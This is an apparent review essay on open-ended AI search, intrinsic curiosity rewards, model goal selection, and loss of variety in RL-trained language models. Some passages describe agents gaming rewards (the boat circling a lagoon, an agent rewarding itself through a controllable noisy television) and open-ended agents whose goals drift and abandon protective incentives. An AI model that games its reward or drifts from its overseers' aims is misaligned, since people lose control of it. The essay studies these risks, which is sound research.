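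An agent with no memory published duplicates, and letting it remember a single step helped a great deal. With ten steps of memory, however, the archive filled up with nearly photographic images of the tops of soda cans. The project's website, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), lists the top-rated images from one such run, and all of them are can lids with perfect scores. Earle and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been reinforcing its own earlier preferences. If so, the goals it chose as it went along had turned into a fixed target that no one had set.

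The personalities are short descriptions written by another language model, and the program adds one to the agent's instructions at the start of each session. Using ten personalities didn't help. One agent, told that it was searching for the dry red of terracotta clay, published a large set of almost identical red squares. With so few personalities, each agent could usually find its own earlier work among the 100 images it was offered and continue from that. With 1,000, an agent would rarely see its own work and would probably have to continue from an image that suited another agent. Earle and colleagues think this may explain the greater variety, though they haven't confirmed it. It would fit the view that Picbreeder worked because visitors continued from one another's images.

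Caption coverage with 1,000 personalities slightly exceeded the human figure, but this doesn't mean that the agents matched people. Between 10% and 20% of the images in the archives with many personalities were fine, noisy patterns that people can't interpret. A model may describe such patterns in many different ways, which would raise the score without adding variety that a visitor would recognize. Caption coverage is also a proxy, and here it seems to have diverged from what the researchers wanted.

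Single connections controlled features such as the mouth in the human-bred Skull but not in the copy trained by gradient descent. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* offers some evidence about why, from a skull that the vision-language model bred without a set target. Changing this skull's connections alters it fairly smoothly and keeps it skull-like, but no single connection clearly controls a feature such as the mouth. This suggests that NEAT and the lack of a set target account for part of the original's tidy structure and human choice for the rest. However, this is only one picture, and the model may have started selecting for a skull once one began to emerge.

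### Which goals people and models pick

*OMNI* and *OMNI-EPIC* assume that language models have learned human preferences about what to try next. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this assumption. It compared 175 people with five models on the same game, which each model played 50 times.

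The player is an apprentice alchemist who can brew six potions. On each turn, the player picks a potion, guesses its recipe, which is an ordered list of two or four ingredients, and learns only whether the whole recipe was right. Some of the longer recipes use shorter ones as parts. After a short practice, players have 144 turns to brew whatever they like. They then take a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones, whose recipes they can work out from the others. Nobody earned anything for learning the recipes, so people who explored did so mostly because they wanted to.

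People spread their choices almost evenly over the six potions. Most kept the same goal for a while and then moved on, and they picked the same potion twice in a row 54% of the time. They brewed correctly on 40% of their free turns and got 64% right on the test of familiar potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the free turns but worse on the test, because they tended to find one recipe that worked and repeat it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout the standard version. Unlike people, most of the models also favoured the first potion on the list.

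Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception. It had nearly perfect scores on the familiar potions, and it chose easy potions and repeated its choices about as often as people did. But it spread its choices less evenly than people did, and its scores varied less between games than people's scores varied between individuals. Asking the models to reason step by step, asking them to act as human participants, and renaming the potions all made little difference overall.

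A game with six potions can't show how a model would judge a research problem, and newer models may behave differently. Molinaro and colleagues also point out that choosing the same goals as people isn't always desirable. The models' lack of variation matters more to the narrowing argument than their difference from people. Fifty runs of one model may all overlook the same things because they aren't independent judgments. A designer who replaces many people with one model could lose the variety in human judgment while still being bound by its limits.

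### What agreement among mathematicians shows

If interest were purely a matter of taste, other people would have little reason to accept goals chosen by what one group finds interesting. To test how far mathematicians share a standard of interest, Gangloff looked at which theorems they single out. The main source was Mathlib, a large library of theorems with computer-checked proofs. Contributors mark the main results in each file, curators put theorems on lists such as "100 theorems", and the community names some theorems, such as Fermat's little theorem.

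Gangloff described each theorem by features available as soon as someone has proved it, including the length of its statement and proof, the chain of earlier results it rests on, and the range of subfields its proof uses. A statistical model then gave each feature a weight and added them up. The test was how often a theorem that a group had singled out received a higher score than one it hadn't, where guessing would give 0.5. Gangloff fitted separate weights for each group and also one set of weights for all three. If $A$ is the result of the test, the share of a group's signal that the shared weights keep is

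$$s = \frac{A_{\text{shared}} - 0.5}{A_{\text{own}} - 0.5}$$

| How people singled out the theorem | Own weights | Shared weights | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as a main result | 0.783 | 0.758 | 91% |
| Put on a list | 0.833 | 0.829 | 99% |
| Given a name | 0.830 | 0.822 | 98% |

The shared weights favour long proofs of short statements, deep chains of earlier results, and proofs that draw on several subfields. Surprisingly, separate weights for algebra, probability and other subfields did not improve the predictions. Individual researchers had stable differences in taste, but these were small compared with what they shared.

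These percentages are shares of what the features can predict, so both the numerator and the denominator leave out any preference that the features can't express. The three groups mostly chose different theorems. Any two groups shared only 3% to 10% of the theorems that at least one of them had singled out. The groups seem to look for similar qualities but pick different examples, perhaps because a list of landmarks and a summary of a file serve different purposes.

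Mathematicians have similar educations and learn the same famous results, so they may agree because of what they were taught rather than because of anything in the theorems. Their agreement therefore doesn't make the standard objective, just as thermometers from the same faulty batch can give the same reading and all be wrong. Gangloff calls such agreement between people intersubjectivity, and treats a standard as more objective the more widely it holds among people with different backgrounds.

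The standard partly holds outside Mathlib. On Metamath, a library with a different community and logical system, Mathlib's weights predicted the "100 theorems" list almost as well as Metamath's own weights (0.769 against 0.778). But Mathlib's weights scored 0.416, worse than guessing, on results with ordinary names, such as the commutative law. The features were also much less predictive in ordinary research papers, where a program can't easily trace what a proof depends on.

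The groups in these tests are all people doing mathematics today, so even perfect agreement among them couldn't show whether a very different learner would value the same theorems. Adding a language model as a judge wouldn't help, since it learned from what those people wrote. The transfer between libraries is weak evidence against the idea that a machine's best next theorem is in an area people would never explore. A deep result that connects several subfields might be useful to any learner that has to build on it.

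Knowing how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve predictions of whether people had singled it out, so mathematicians' choices of theorems were largely predictable from the start. For definitions, however, later use was the best predictor, scoring 0.677. Features available at the outset scored only 0.609, and a language-model judge scored 0.549, barely better than guessing. A definition's value lies in the theorems it makes possible, and those don't exist yet when someone has to decide whether to keep it. Gangloff suggests that an exploring program could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them later by their use.

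## Measures of interest that a learner computes for itself

If human interest is too narrow a guide, a program could choose what to study by tracking its own predictions. An intrinsic reward is one that an agent computes from its own experience.

Suppose a learner can watch any of three screens. Each shows a stream of symbols, and the learner tries to predict every symbol before it appears. The loss for each prediction is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the learner gave to the symbol that appeared. This is the loss that language models use, but measured in bits. A probability of 1 in 256 gives a loss of 8 bits. The table shows the average loss per symbol before and after the learner studies each screen for an hour.

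| Screen | Cost before study | Cost after study |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Mastered pattern | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learnable pattern | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The simplest measure of interest counts visits. If the learner has been in situation $s$ a total of $n(s)$ times, a common reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

After 25 visits to each of the three screens, this reward is 0.2 for all of them, so it does not lead the learner to choose one over another.

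Prediction error rewards the learner for being surprised. Let $p_0$ be the learner's probabilities before study and $p_1$ its probabilities afterwards. The reward for seeing symbol $x$ is

$$r = -\log_2 p_0(x)$$

A learner that follows this measure watches the noise, which scores 8.0 against 5.0 for the learnable pattern. Learning progress rewards the improvement instead:

$$r = \log_2 p_1(x) - \log_2 p_0(x)$$

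The learnable pattern now scores 2.0 on average, and the other two screens score 0.

Information gain measures how far the learner's beliefs move. The learner holds several hypotheses $\theta$ about how its world works, and the reward is

$$r = \sum_\theta p_1(\theta)\,\log_2\frac{p_1(\theta)}{p_0(\theta)}$$

If two rules for the learnable screen seem equally likely at first, and study raises the probability of one to 90%, the gain is about 0.53 bits. The noise is equally probable under both rules, so the gain from watching it is zero.

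Compression progress is the number of bits the learner saves in storing everything it has seen. If $L(M)$ is the length of a model and $L(D \mid M)$ is the length of the data when encoded with that model, then

$$r = \bigl[L(M_0) + L(D \mid M_0)\bigr] - \bigl[L(M_1) + L(D \mid M_1)\bigr]$$

After studying, a learner can encode 1,000 symbols from the learnable screen in 3,000 bits instead of 5,000. If its new model takes 500 more bits to write down than the old one, its progress is 1,500 bits. Including the model's size keeps rote memorisation from counting as progress. A learner that memorised 1,000 symbols of noise would save the 8,000 bits needed to encode them, but its model would grow by 8,000 bits to store the list.

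Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, defines how interesting something is as the rate at which the observer gets better at compressing it. He treats Newton's law of gravity as a large step in compression, because a short formula greatly shortens the record of many falling objects. A dark room and a screen of white noise are both boring by this definition, because the room leaves nothing more to compress and the noise can't be compressed at all.

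### The noisy television

A learner rewarded for prediction error may sit in front of random noise indefinitely, which researchers call the noisy television problem. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that for an ideal learner,

$$\text{expected prediction error} = \text{expected information gain} + \text{noise}$$

where the noise is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew exactly how its world worked. Without noise, prediction error is therefore as good a guide as information gain. Elmoznino and colleagues tested this on Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a hidden colour code and learns how close each guess was. An agent trained on prediction error did about as well as one trained to break the code. The researchers then made one colour unreliable, so that guessing it produced partly random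 feedback. The agent trained on prediction error now did worse than one guessing at random, while agents trained on two measures of learning progress still did well.

Prediction error can work surprisingly well as a reward in environments with little noise, which include many of those researchers use for testing. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents never saw the game score, yet they beat random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they represented the screen. In Breakout, each brick that the ball knocks out leaves a less familiar pattern, while losing the last life brings back the full wall that the agent already knows, so an agent seeking surprise has a reason to keep the ball in play. But when Burda and colleagues put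 a television in a maze and let the agent control it, the agent could reward itself without making progress.

An agent guided by learning progress does not always do better than one that wanders at random. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares several measures on a grid of 900 cells, half of which show a fixed pattern while the rest show noise. After 35,000 steps, an agent following prediction error had an average error of 7.1 on the fixed cells, about as high as the lowest possible error on the noisy cells. The average was 2.9 for an agent using an early version of learning progress from 1991 and 2.3 for one wandering at random. The comparison probably favors the random agent, because the grid is small enough to cover by wandering. Still, it shows that a soundly defined measure can be a poor guide when the learner has to estimate it from noisy data.

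### Scores that come too late

Learning progress also takes a lot of computation to measure, because the learner has to train on something before it can compare its predictions from before and after. In 2017, *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* stated that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure it. Elmoznino and colleagues tried to avoid the retraining by using a sequence model that improves its predictions as it reads, without changing its weights. They measure how much better the model predicts the rest of a record when a given observation is included than when it is hidden. They prove that no reward based on a limited number of such predictions matches information gain on average in every environment. Such a reward can come close when each experiment's result is independent of the previous ones, as in Mastermind.

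Even if the measurement took less compute, the learner would get the result only after it had made its choice. By the time it knows that the third screen was worth 2.0 bits a symbol, it has used up its hour. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that a self-improving system needs to know how much it can still learn, and that it can't find out by training on everything. They ask whether past progress can predict future progress.

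Their analysis starts from the length of the shortest description of some data that a learner has found so far. As the learner tries more complicated models, this length stays level for long stretches and drops when a model captures a new regularity. Suppose the last drop came with a model of $m$ bits, and the learner has now tried models of up to $t$ bits. For data drawn from either of two very general distributions, the chance of any further drop is roughly

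$$P(\text{further drop}) \approx 2^{-(t-m)}$$

Each extra bit without progress halves the chance, so another 20 bits reduce it about a millionfold. The formula omits a factor that can grow as a power of the data's length, so it is of little use for judging short stalls. The size of earlier drops hardly matters, although many practical methods rely mainly on it.

Expected progress depends on the assumed source of the data. Under one distribution, a monkey types the data at random. Under a second, it types a program that prints the data, which makes hidden structure more likely. If the current description is 100 bits longer than $t$, a further drop is about 99 times as likely under the second distribution and shortens the description by an average of 50 bits instead of 2, so the expected progress is about 2,475 times as large. Under a third distribution, which also penalises slow programs,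 the learner can expect almost no further progress, because it would probably have found any regularity already.

The theorem measures effort on a scale that corresponds to running times no real computer could reach. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also tested the idea on three kinds of simple computer:

- 2-tag systems, which repeatedly remove symbols from one end of a string and add others at the other end (about 120 million programs)
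- Rule 110, a row of cells that each update according to their neighbours (about 34 million)
- Brainfuck, a programming language with only eight instructions (about 2.3 billion)

They ran every program for up to 100,000 steps and found outputs that several programs could produce, some shorter but slower than others. On all three computers, the longer it had been since a shorter program last appeared, the less the program length fell afterwards, on average.

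These programs are tiny, so the tests don't show how well the rule would work for a neural network. On Sheppard and colleagues' division task, where success on new problems comes late, a learner that watched only its score on those problems might give up just before it began to succeed. Herrmann and Schmidhuber themselves expect the whole history of progress to matter in richly structured subjects such as biology and the weather. The rule also needs some progress to measure, so it can help a learner decide whether to continue a task but not which untouched task to try.

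### Novelty and learnability to an observer

The same two requirements, that something be new and that it be possible to learn from, can define a whole process instead of a single object. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Edward Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that produces a sequence of things, such as designs or proofs, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting item $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items. The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every later item $T$, a still later item $T'$ is harder to predict:

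$$E[\ell(t,T')] > E[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more items always makes a later one easier to predict, so that for $t < t' < T$,

$$E[\ell(t',T)] < E[\ell(t,T)]$$

Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable. A television showing noise is not novel, because once the observer has learned the odds, every picture is equally hard to predict. If the television keeps switching to unrelated kinds of noise, it is not learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

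Whether a series of designs is open-ended depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse can't learn from it, and an alien with a vast knowledge of aircraft would find nothing new in it. The observer's measure of error also determines which features count. For example, a student reading research papers would pay attention to the methods and ignore the font. Hughes and colleagues say that the choice of error measure is what "interesting" means in their definition.

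If the observer is a person, the definition again depends on human interest. Hughes and colleagues prefer a human observer for safety and because they want results that people value. They also allow a system to be its own observer, as a Go program is when it learns by playing against itself. Such a system could remain open-ended to itself as observer long after people could no longer follow it.

Neither kind of observer guarantees that a system will search widely. A system can keep producing things that are new and learnable and still leave large gaps in what it explores. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human experts, yet other researchers later found strategies that amateurs could learn and that beat reimplementations of its successor, AlphaZero.

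### What people still choose

Even when a learner computes its own measure of interest, people usually choose what goes into it. In novelty search, someone has to decide which differences in behaviour count, and with intrinsic rewards, someone has to decide which differences in the agent's observations count. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* gives the example of an agent that tries to predict every pixel of a view of moving leaves. The agent stays interested in the leaves because its predictions keep failing. The paper's remedy is to have the agent predict only features that it can influence or that can affect it.

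That remedy can also fail. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that an agent with a remote control can still get stuck, because it influences the noise. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) considers a measure that ignores a television flipping between a few fixed pictures, and points out that a television showing an endless series of new pictures could still trap the agent. Features can also exclude too much. The planets are beyond an agent's control and rarely affect what it is doing, so a filter meant to remove leaves might remove them too, although their movements helped people discover the law of gravity.

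Visit counts depend on the model for a similar reason. In a world with more possible images than an agent could ever see, almost every image is new, so counting visits requires a model that groups images to be treated as the same. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that the measure then depends completely on this model. Their own predictions also depend completely on the assumed distribution of the data.

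The environment may contribute even more. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity does well in games because designers are good at arranging challenges that lead players onwards. Where a game's score has little to do with exploring, a curious agent can do worse than random play. A limited environment also eventually runs out of things to learn. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent that trained on tasks drawn from 25 billion variants in simulated 3D worlds but produced little new after about a month.

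People also decide when an attempt ends, which can reveal the intended aim to the agent. In some Atari games, a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough to produce a high score. Burda and colleagues therefore hid the end of each game from their agents, so that dying only returned them to a familiar screen. Someone also has to decide how long progress must stall before the learner stops attempting a task. All these choices can narrow what an agent learns, and they are easier to overlook than a list of interesting tasks because they look like technical settings.

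### Agents that choose their own rewards

In most of this work the agent receives an intrinsic reward for whatever it does. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes an agent that sets itself a goal and then learns to reach it. The reward function for each goal gives 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere. A higher-level rule, which Gershman calls a subjective function, chooses the goal according to the agent's current state.

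If the rule favoured the goal with the highest return, the agent would keep choosing the easiest one. Gershman instead has it choose the goal on which it expects to exceed its own estimate by the most. If $V_g$ is the return the agent will get by pursuing the goal and $\hat V_g$ is its current estimate of that return, the score is

$$U_g = V_g - \hat V_g$$

A mastered goal might score $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$, and an impossible one $0 - 0 = 0$. A goal that the agent has just become able to reach might score $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$. Once the agent has learned to expect success, this score also falls to 0, and the agent moves on to another goal.

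The score is the discounted sum of the agent's reward prediction errors along the way. Each error is the ordinary reward plus a potential-based shaping reward, with the agent's own estimate as the potential. So while the estimate stays fixed, the agent's best policy for a given goal is the same as for the ordinary reward.

According to Gershman, if an agent that picks its own rewards made everything rewarding and then did nothing, it would soon expect a high reward everywhere, and its score would drop to 0. The agent could instead keep its estimates low by learning slowly, but he argues that this would reduce its return, which a more general version of the score also counts.

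The harder problem is again timing, because the agent has to predict how far it will exceed its own prediction before it chooses a goal. If it could do that reliably, it could correct the original prediction instead. It might estimate the difference from how quickly it improved on similar goals. Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. A designer also still has to supply the rule for choosing goals and the set of states that can serve as goals.

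### What people give up

An agent that sets its own goals may learn nothing that people want. Gershman gives human examples from *Guinness World Records*, including a man who visited 46,495 pubs. This took persistence and organisation, but few people would pay for a machine that developed those skills in the same way. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system working on all of mathematics or all proteins might end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

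Such a system is also harder to control because the designer influences it indirectly, as Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. In an ordinary search, the designer tries to turn the intended aim directly into an objective, whereas in an open-ended search the objective is often only a guess about what will lead to useful inventions. The designer is then more like someone regulating an economy than someone designing a product.

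Evolution shows that agents' goals can differ greatly from the objective of the search that produced them. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but the people it produced want food, sex and company, and use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that much of what is worthwhile in human life, such as justice and creativity, exists because people can pursue more than reproduction. An open-ended search might likewise produce agents with better aims than the incentives it began with. This offers designers limited reassurance, because such agents can also abandon incentives that protect people.

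*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that this unpredictability is part of what makes a system open-ended. With a fixed reward function, people can at least expect a trained agent to favour behaviour that scores well, although that behaviour may not be what they wanted, as the boat that circled in a lagoon showed. OpenAI could explain the boat's behaviour from the score and knew what to change, but an agent that keeps revising its goals may leave nothing so simple to inspect. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which describes agents that improve themselves through open-ended search, expresses confidence that its experiments were safe but accepts that larger versions might not be.

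Hughes and colleagues reply that safety and usefulness partly coincide. A system whose results people can't understand is no longer open-ended for them, so its designers have a practical reason to make it explain its results. This incentive helps with obscure results, but not with harmful ones that are easy to understand. For example, a series of increasingly effective weapons could be both novel and learnable.

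Another option is to let people steer the search as it runs. Breeders have had some success with this, producing tame foxes in about 30 generations. But Ecoffet and colleagues also mention the cane toads released in Australia, which did great ecological damage and had no effect on the problem they were meant to solve. Steering also takes a lot of human effort, so the researchers suggest training a model of people's preferences to do some of it. That would make the search more useful to people, but the search would again be limited by what people find interesting.

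Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations and mostly propose experiments. Researchers could copy an open-ended search partway through, run the copies separately, and measure how far their results diverge. They could also use novelty search to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without trying any that hit a wall. The search would have to identify a bad behaviour before trying it, without having tried anything similar.

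## Loss of variety in language models trained on approval and checked answers

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that gets the same request for a joke about coffee five times. Each time, it answers that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. Its training data almost certainly included other jokes about coffee, so something has made the model very unlikely to tell them.

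Language models may lose variety in training because the people who judged their answers liked familiar text. If so, developers could collect different judgements. Another possible cause is that the training method makes a model concentrate on a few answers whatever the reward. In that case, the model would lose variety even with perfect judgements, or when a program checks the answers.

### What training with a penalty aims at

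Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward, to keep the trained model close to the starting one. For a given question, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the trained model's, and $r(y)$ the reward. Training then tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence, and $\beta$ sets how much it costs to move away from the starting model. To find the best $\pi$, define

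$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. If we put this into the objective, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Training can't change $\beta \log Z$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models agree, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. Perfect training therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.

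### A taste for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues suggest that raters reward an answer partly for being typical. They measure typicality by how probable the starting model finds the text, since that model learned from a vast amount of human writing. If $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and $\alpha$ the strength of the bias, the reward is

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

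Putting this into the formula for $\pi^*$ turns the bias into an exponent:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6. If the starting model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time, the trained model gives them 92% and 8% of the time, because $0.6^6$ is about 0.047 and $0.4^6$ is about 0.004. The raters' bias gave the more common answer only 0.2 points more reward. The effect is far larger for rarer answers. A joke that started out ten times as likely as another ends up a million times as likely.

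*Verbalized Sampling* tests for this bias in HelpSteer, a public collection of answers rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two large models was used to measure typicality.

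Even when two answers are equally correct, the more typical one may be clearer or better organised, and a rater who preferred it for that reason would not be biased. The test also measured typicality as an average per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 shouldn't go directly into the exponent. The test supports the direction of the effect, but the figures of 92% and 8% only illustrate how it works.

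### What the method does with any reward

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that training can remove variety without any help from raters. "Mode collapse" is the usual name for a model settling on one or a few answers. They compare the final probabilities of two answers $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

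The table applies this to answers A and B, which again start at 60% and 40%.

| Reward | $\beta$ | A after training | B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
| Equal, plus a typicality bias of 0.5 | 0.1 | 92% | 8% |
| B higher by 0.1 | 0.1 | 36% | 64% |
| B higher by 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| B higher by 0.1, plus a typicality bias of 0.5 | 0.1 | 81% | 19% |

With a weak penalty, a small difference in reward almost eliminates the lower-scoring answer. GX-Chen and colleagues describe $\beta = 0.001$ as a common setting. At that setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring of two answers that started out equally likely about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. A reward model is rarely accurate to a tenth of a point, so much of this selection may be due to noise. The last row shows the two causes combined, with the raters' bias keeping a worse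 answer ahead of a better one.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues that the objective causes the collapse. Maximising expected return creates the pressure to collapse, it argues, and the penalty merely opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. The proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that the penalty prevents collapse does not contradict this, because it only establishes that no answer's probability falls to exactly zero. An answer could still have a probability of one in $10^{43}$, and a user would never see it.

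Verifiable rewards usually give every correct answer the same score, 1. By the formula, correct answers then keep their starting proportions relative to each other, whatever the value of $\beta$. Training moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones, but an unusual correct answer remains as rare relative to a common one as it was before.

In practice, training can do worse than that. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to produce 1 or 2 at random, giving a reward of 1 for either answer. In all but one of the runs without their remedy, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most runs settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula doesn't explain a run that settles on 2, because it predicts that the less likely of two equally rewarded answers will never become the more likely one. Chance probably contributed, because training uses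 a limited sample of answers, and an answer missing from that sample gets no reward.

### How similar the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured variety in finished models. Each model gave 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, scoring a perfect match as 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

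Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several identical phrases to advertise a phone case. If this is typical, someone who asks several models for ideas gets less variety than they might expect from that many models.

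Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarities need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format even if their ideas differ, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas score above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared subject and format don't fully explain their similarity. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts that the scores for unrelated requests are only a reference for the scale.

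The two groups also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported two main clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, and many rarer comparisons appeared too, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Among answers with only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested eleven other subjects and found that metaphors for time were among the least varied.

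This corrects the description but hardly removes the worry, since models from three companies chose the same image about 80% of the time. Neither group tested people for comparison, though many people would also liken time to a river.

A study of finished models cannot show that rewards made them similar, because models also share training data, including text that other models wrote. It is more useful to compare models before and after post-training, the stage that follows initial training on text. Zhang and colleagues found that post-training reduced variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when instruction-tuned models were asked to choose evenly among several options, they picked the same one in more than 94% of calls. The paper attributes this to instruction tuning. For some requests, the favoured option was over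 a million times as likely as its rival.

But training doesn't always make a model's outputs less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) studies supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Depending on the model and the data, the outputs could be more or less varied than the examples. The paper contrasts this with training on preferences, which earlier work has found to reduce variety.

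### One attempt or many

For tasks with checked answers, researchers measure variety by its usefulness. They let a model try each problem $k$ times and count the problem as solved if any attempt is correct. The share of problems solved this way is called pass@k. To estimate it, they usually collect a larger number of attempts, $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one of them:

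$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

If one of four attempts is correct, for example, pass@2 is $1 - 3/6 = 0.5$.

Suppose the starting model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 6 | 46.9% | 50% |
| 7 | 52.2% | 50% |
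| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but the starting model is better for someone who can check seven or more.

Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which covered mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones. The table gives the percentage solved.

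| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The losses are small compared with the gains, but on new problems the last 300 steps raised the score by 3.2 points at one attempt and lowered it by 4.4 points at 256. The loss also depends on the training algorithm. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, and one slightly raised the score at 256 attempts on both sets of problems.

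Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed questions the model could guess without working them out, and the pattern remained. They also read the working for the hardest problems the models solved in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25. In programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely, the pass@k curves looked much the same.

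Two simple repairs failed. Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of the trained model's word choices to match the starting model's, but the trained model still solved fewer problems than the starting model at high $k$. Adding a weak KL penalty with $\beta = 0.001$ left the score at one attempt about the same but greatly lowered the score at 128 attempts. The penalty was tested at only one setting, but the result counts against relying on it to protect variety.

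### Does training add new abilities?

Yue and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that current training on checked answers adds no fundamentally new reasoning and only makes the model better at finding solutions it could already produce. On the 30 AIME problems of 2024, the starting model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues suggest that the starting model both helps and limits training. There are so many possible texts that the model has to rely on those it is already likely to produce, and attempts that stray far from them are mostly nonsense and earn no reward.

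By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than the model it started from, however many attempts both were given. The network was therefore large enough to solve the extra problems, but it needed ideas from the stronger model's solutions that training on its own attempts hadn't supplied.

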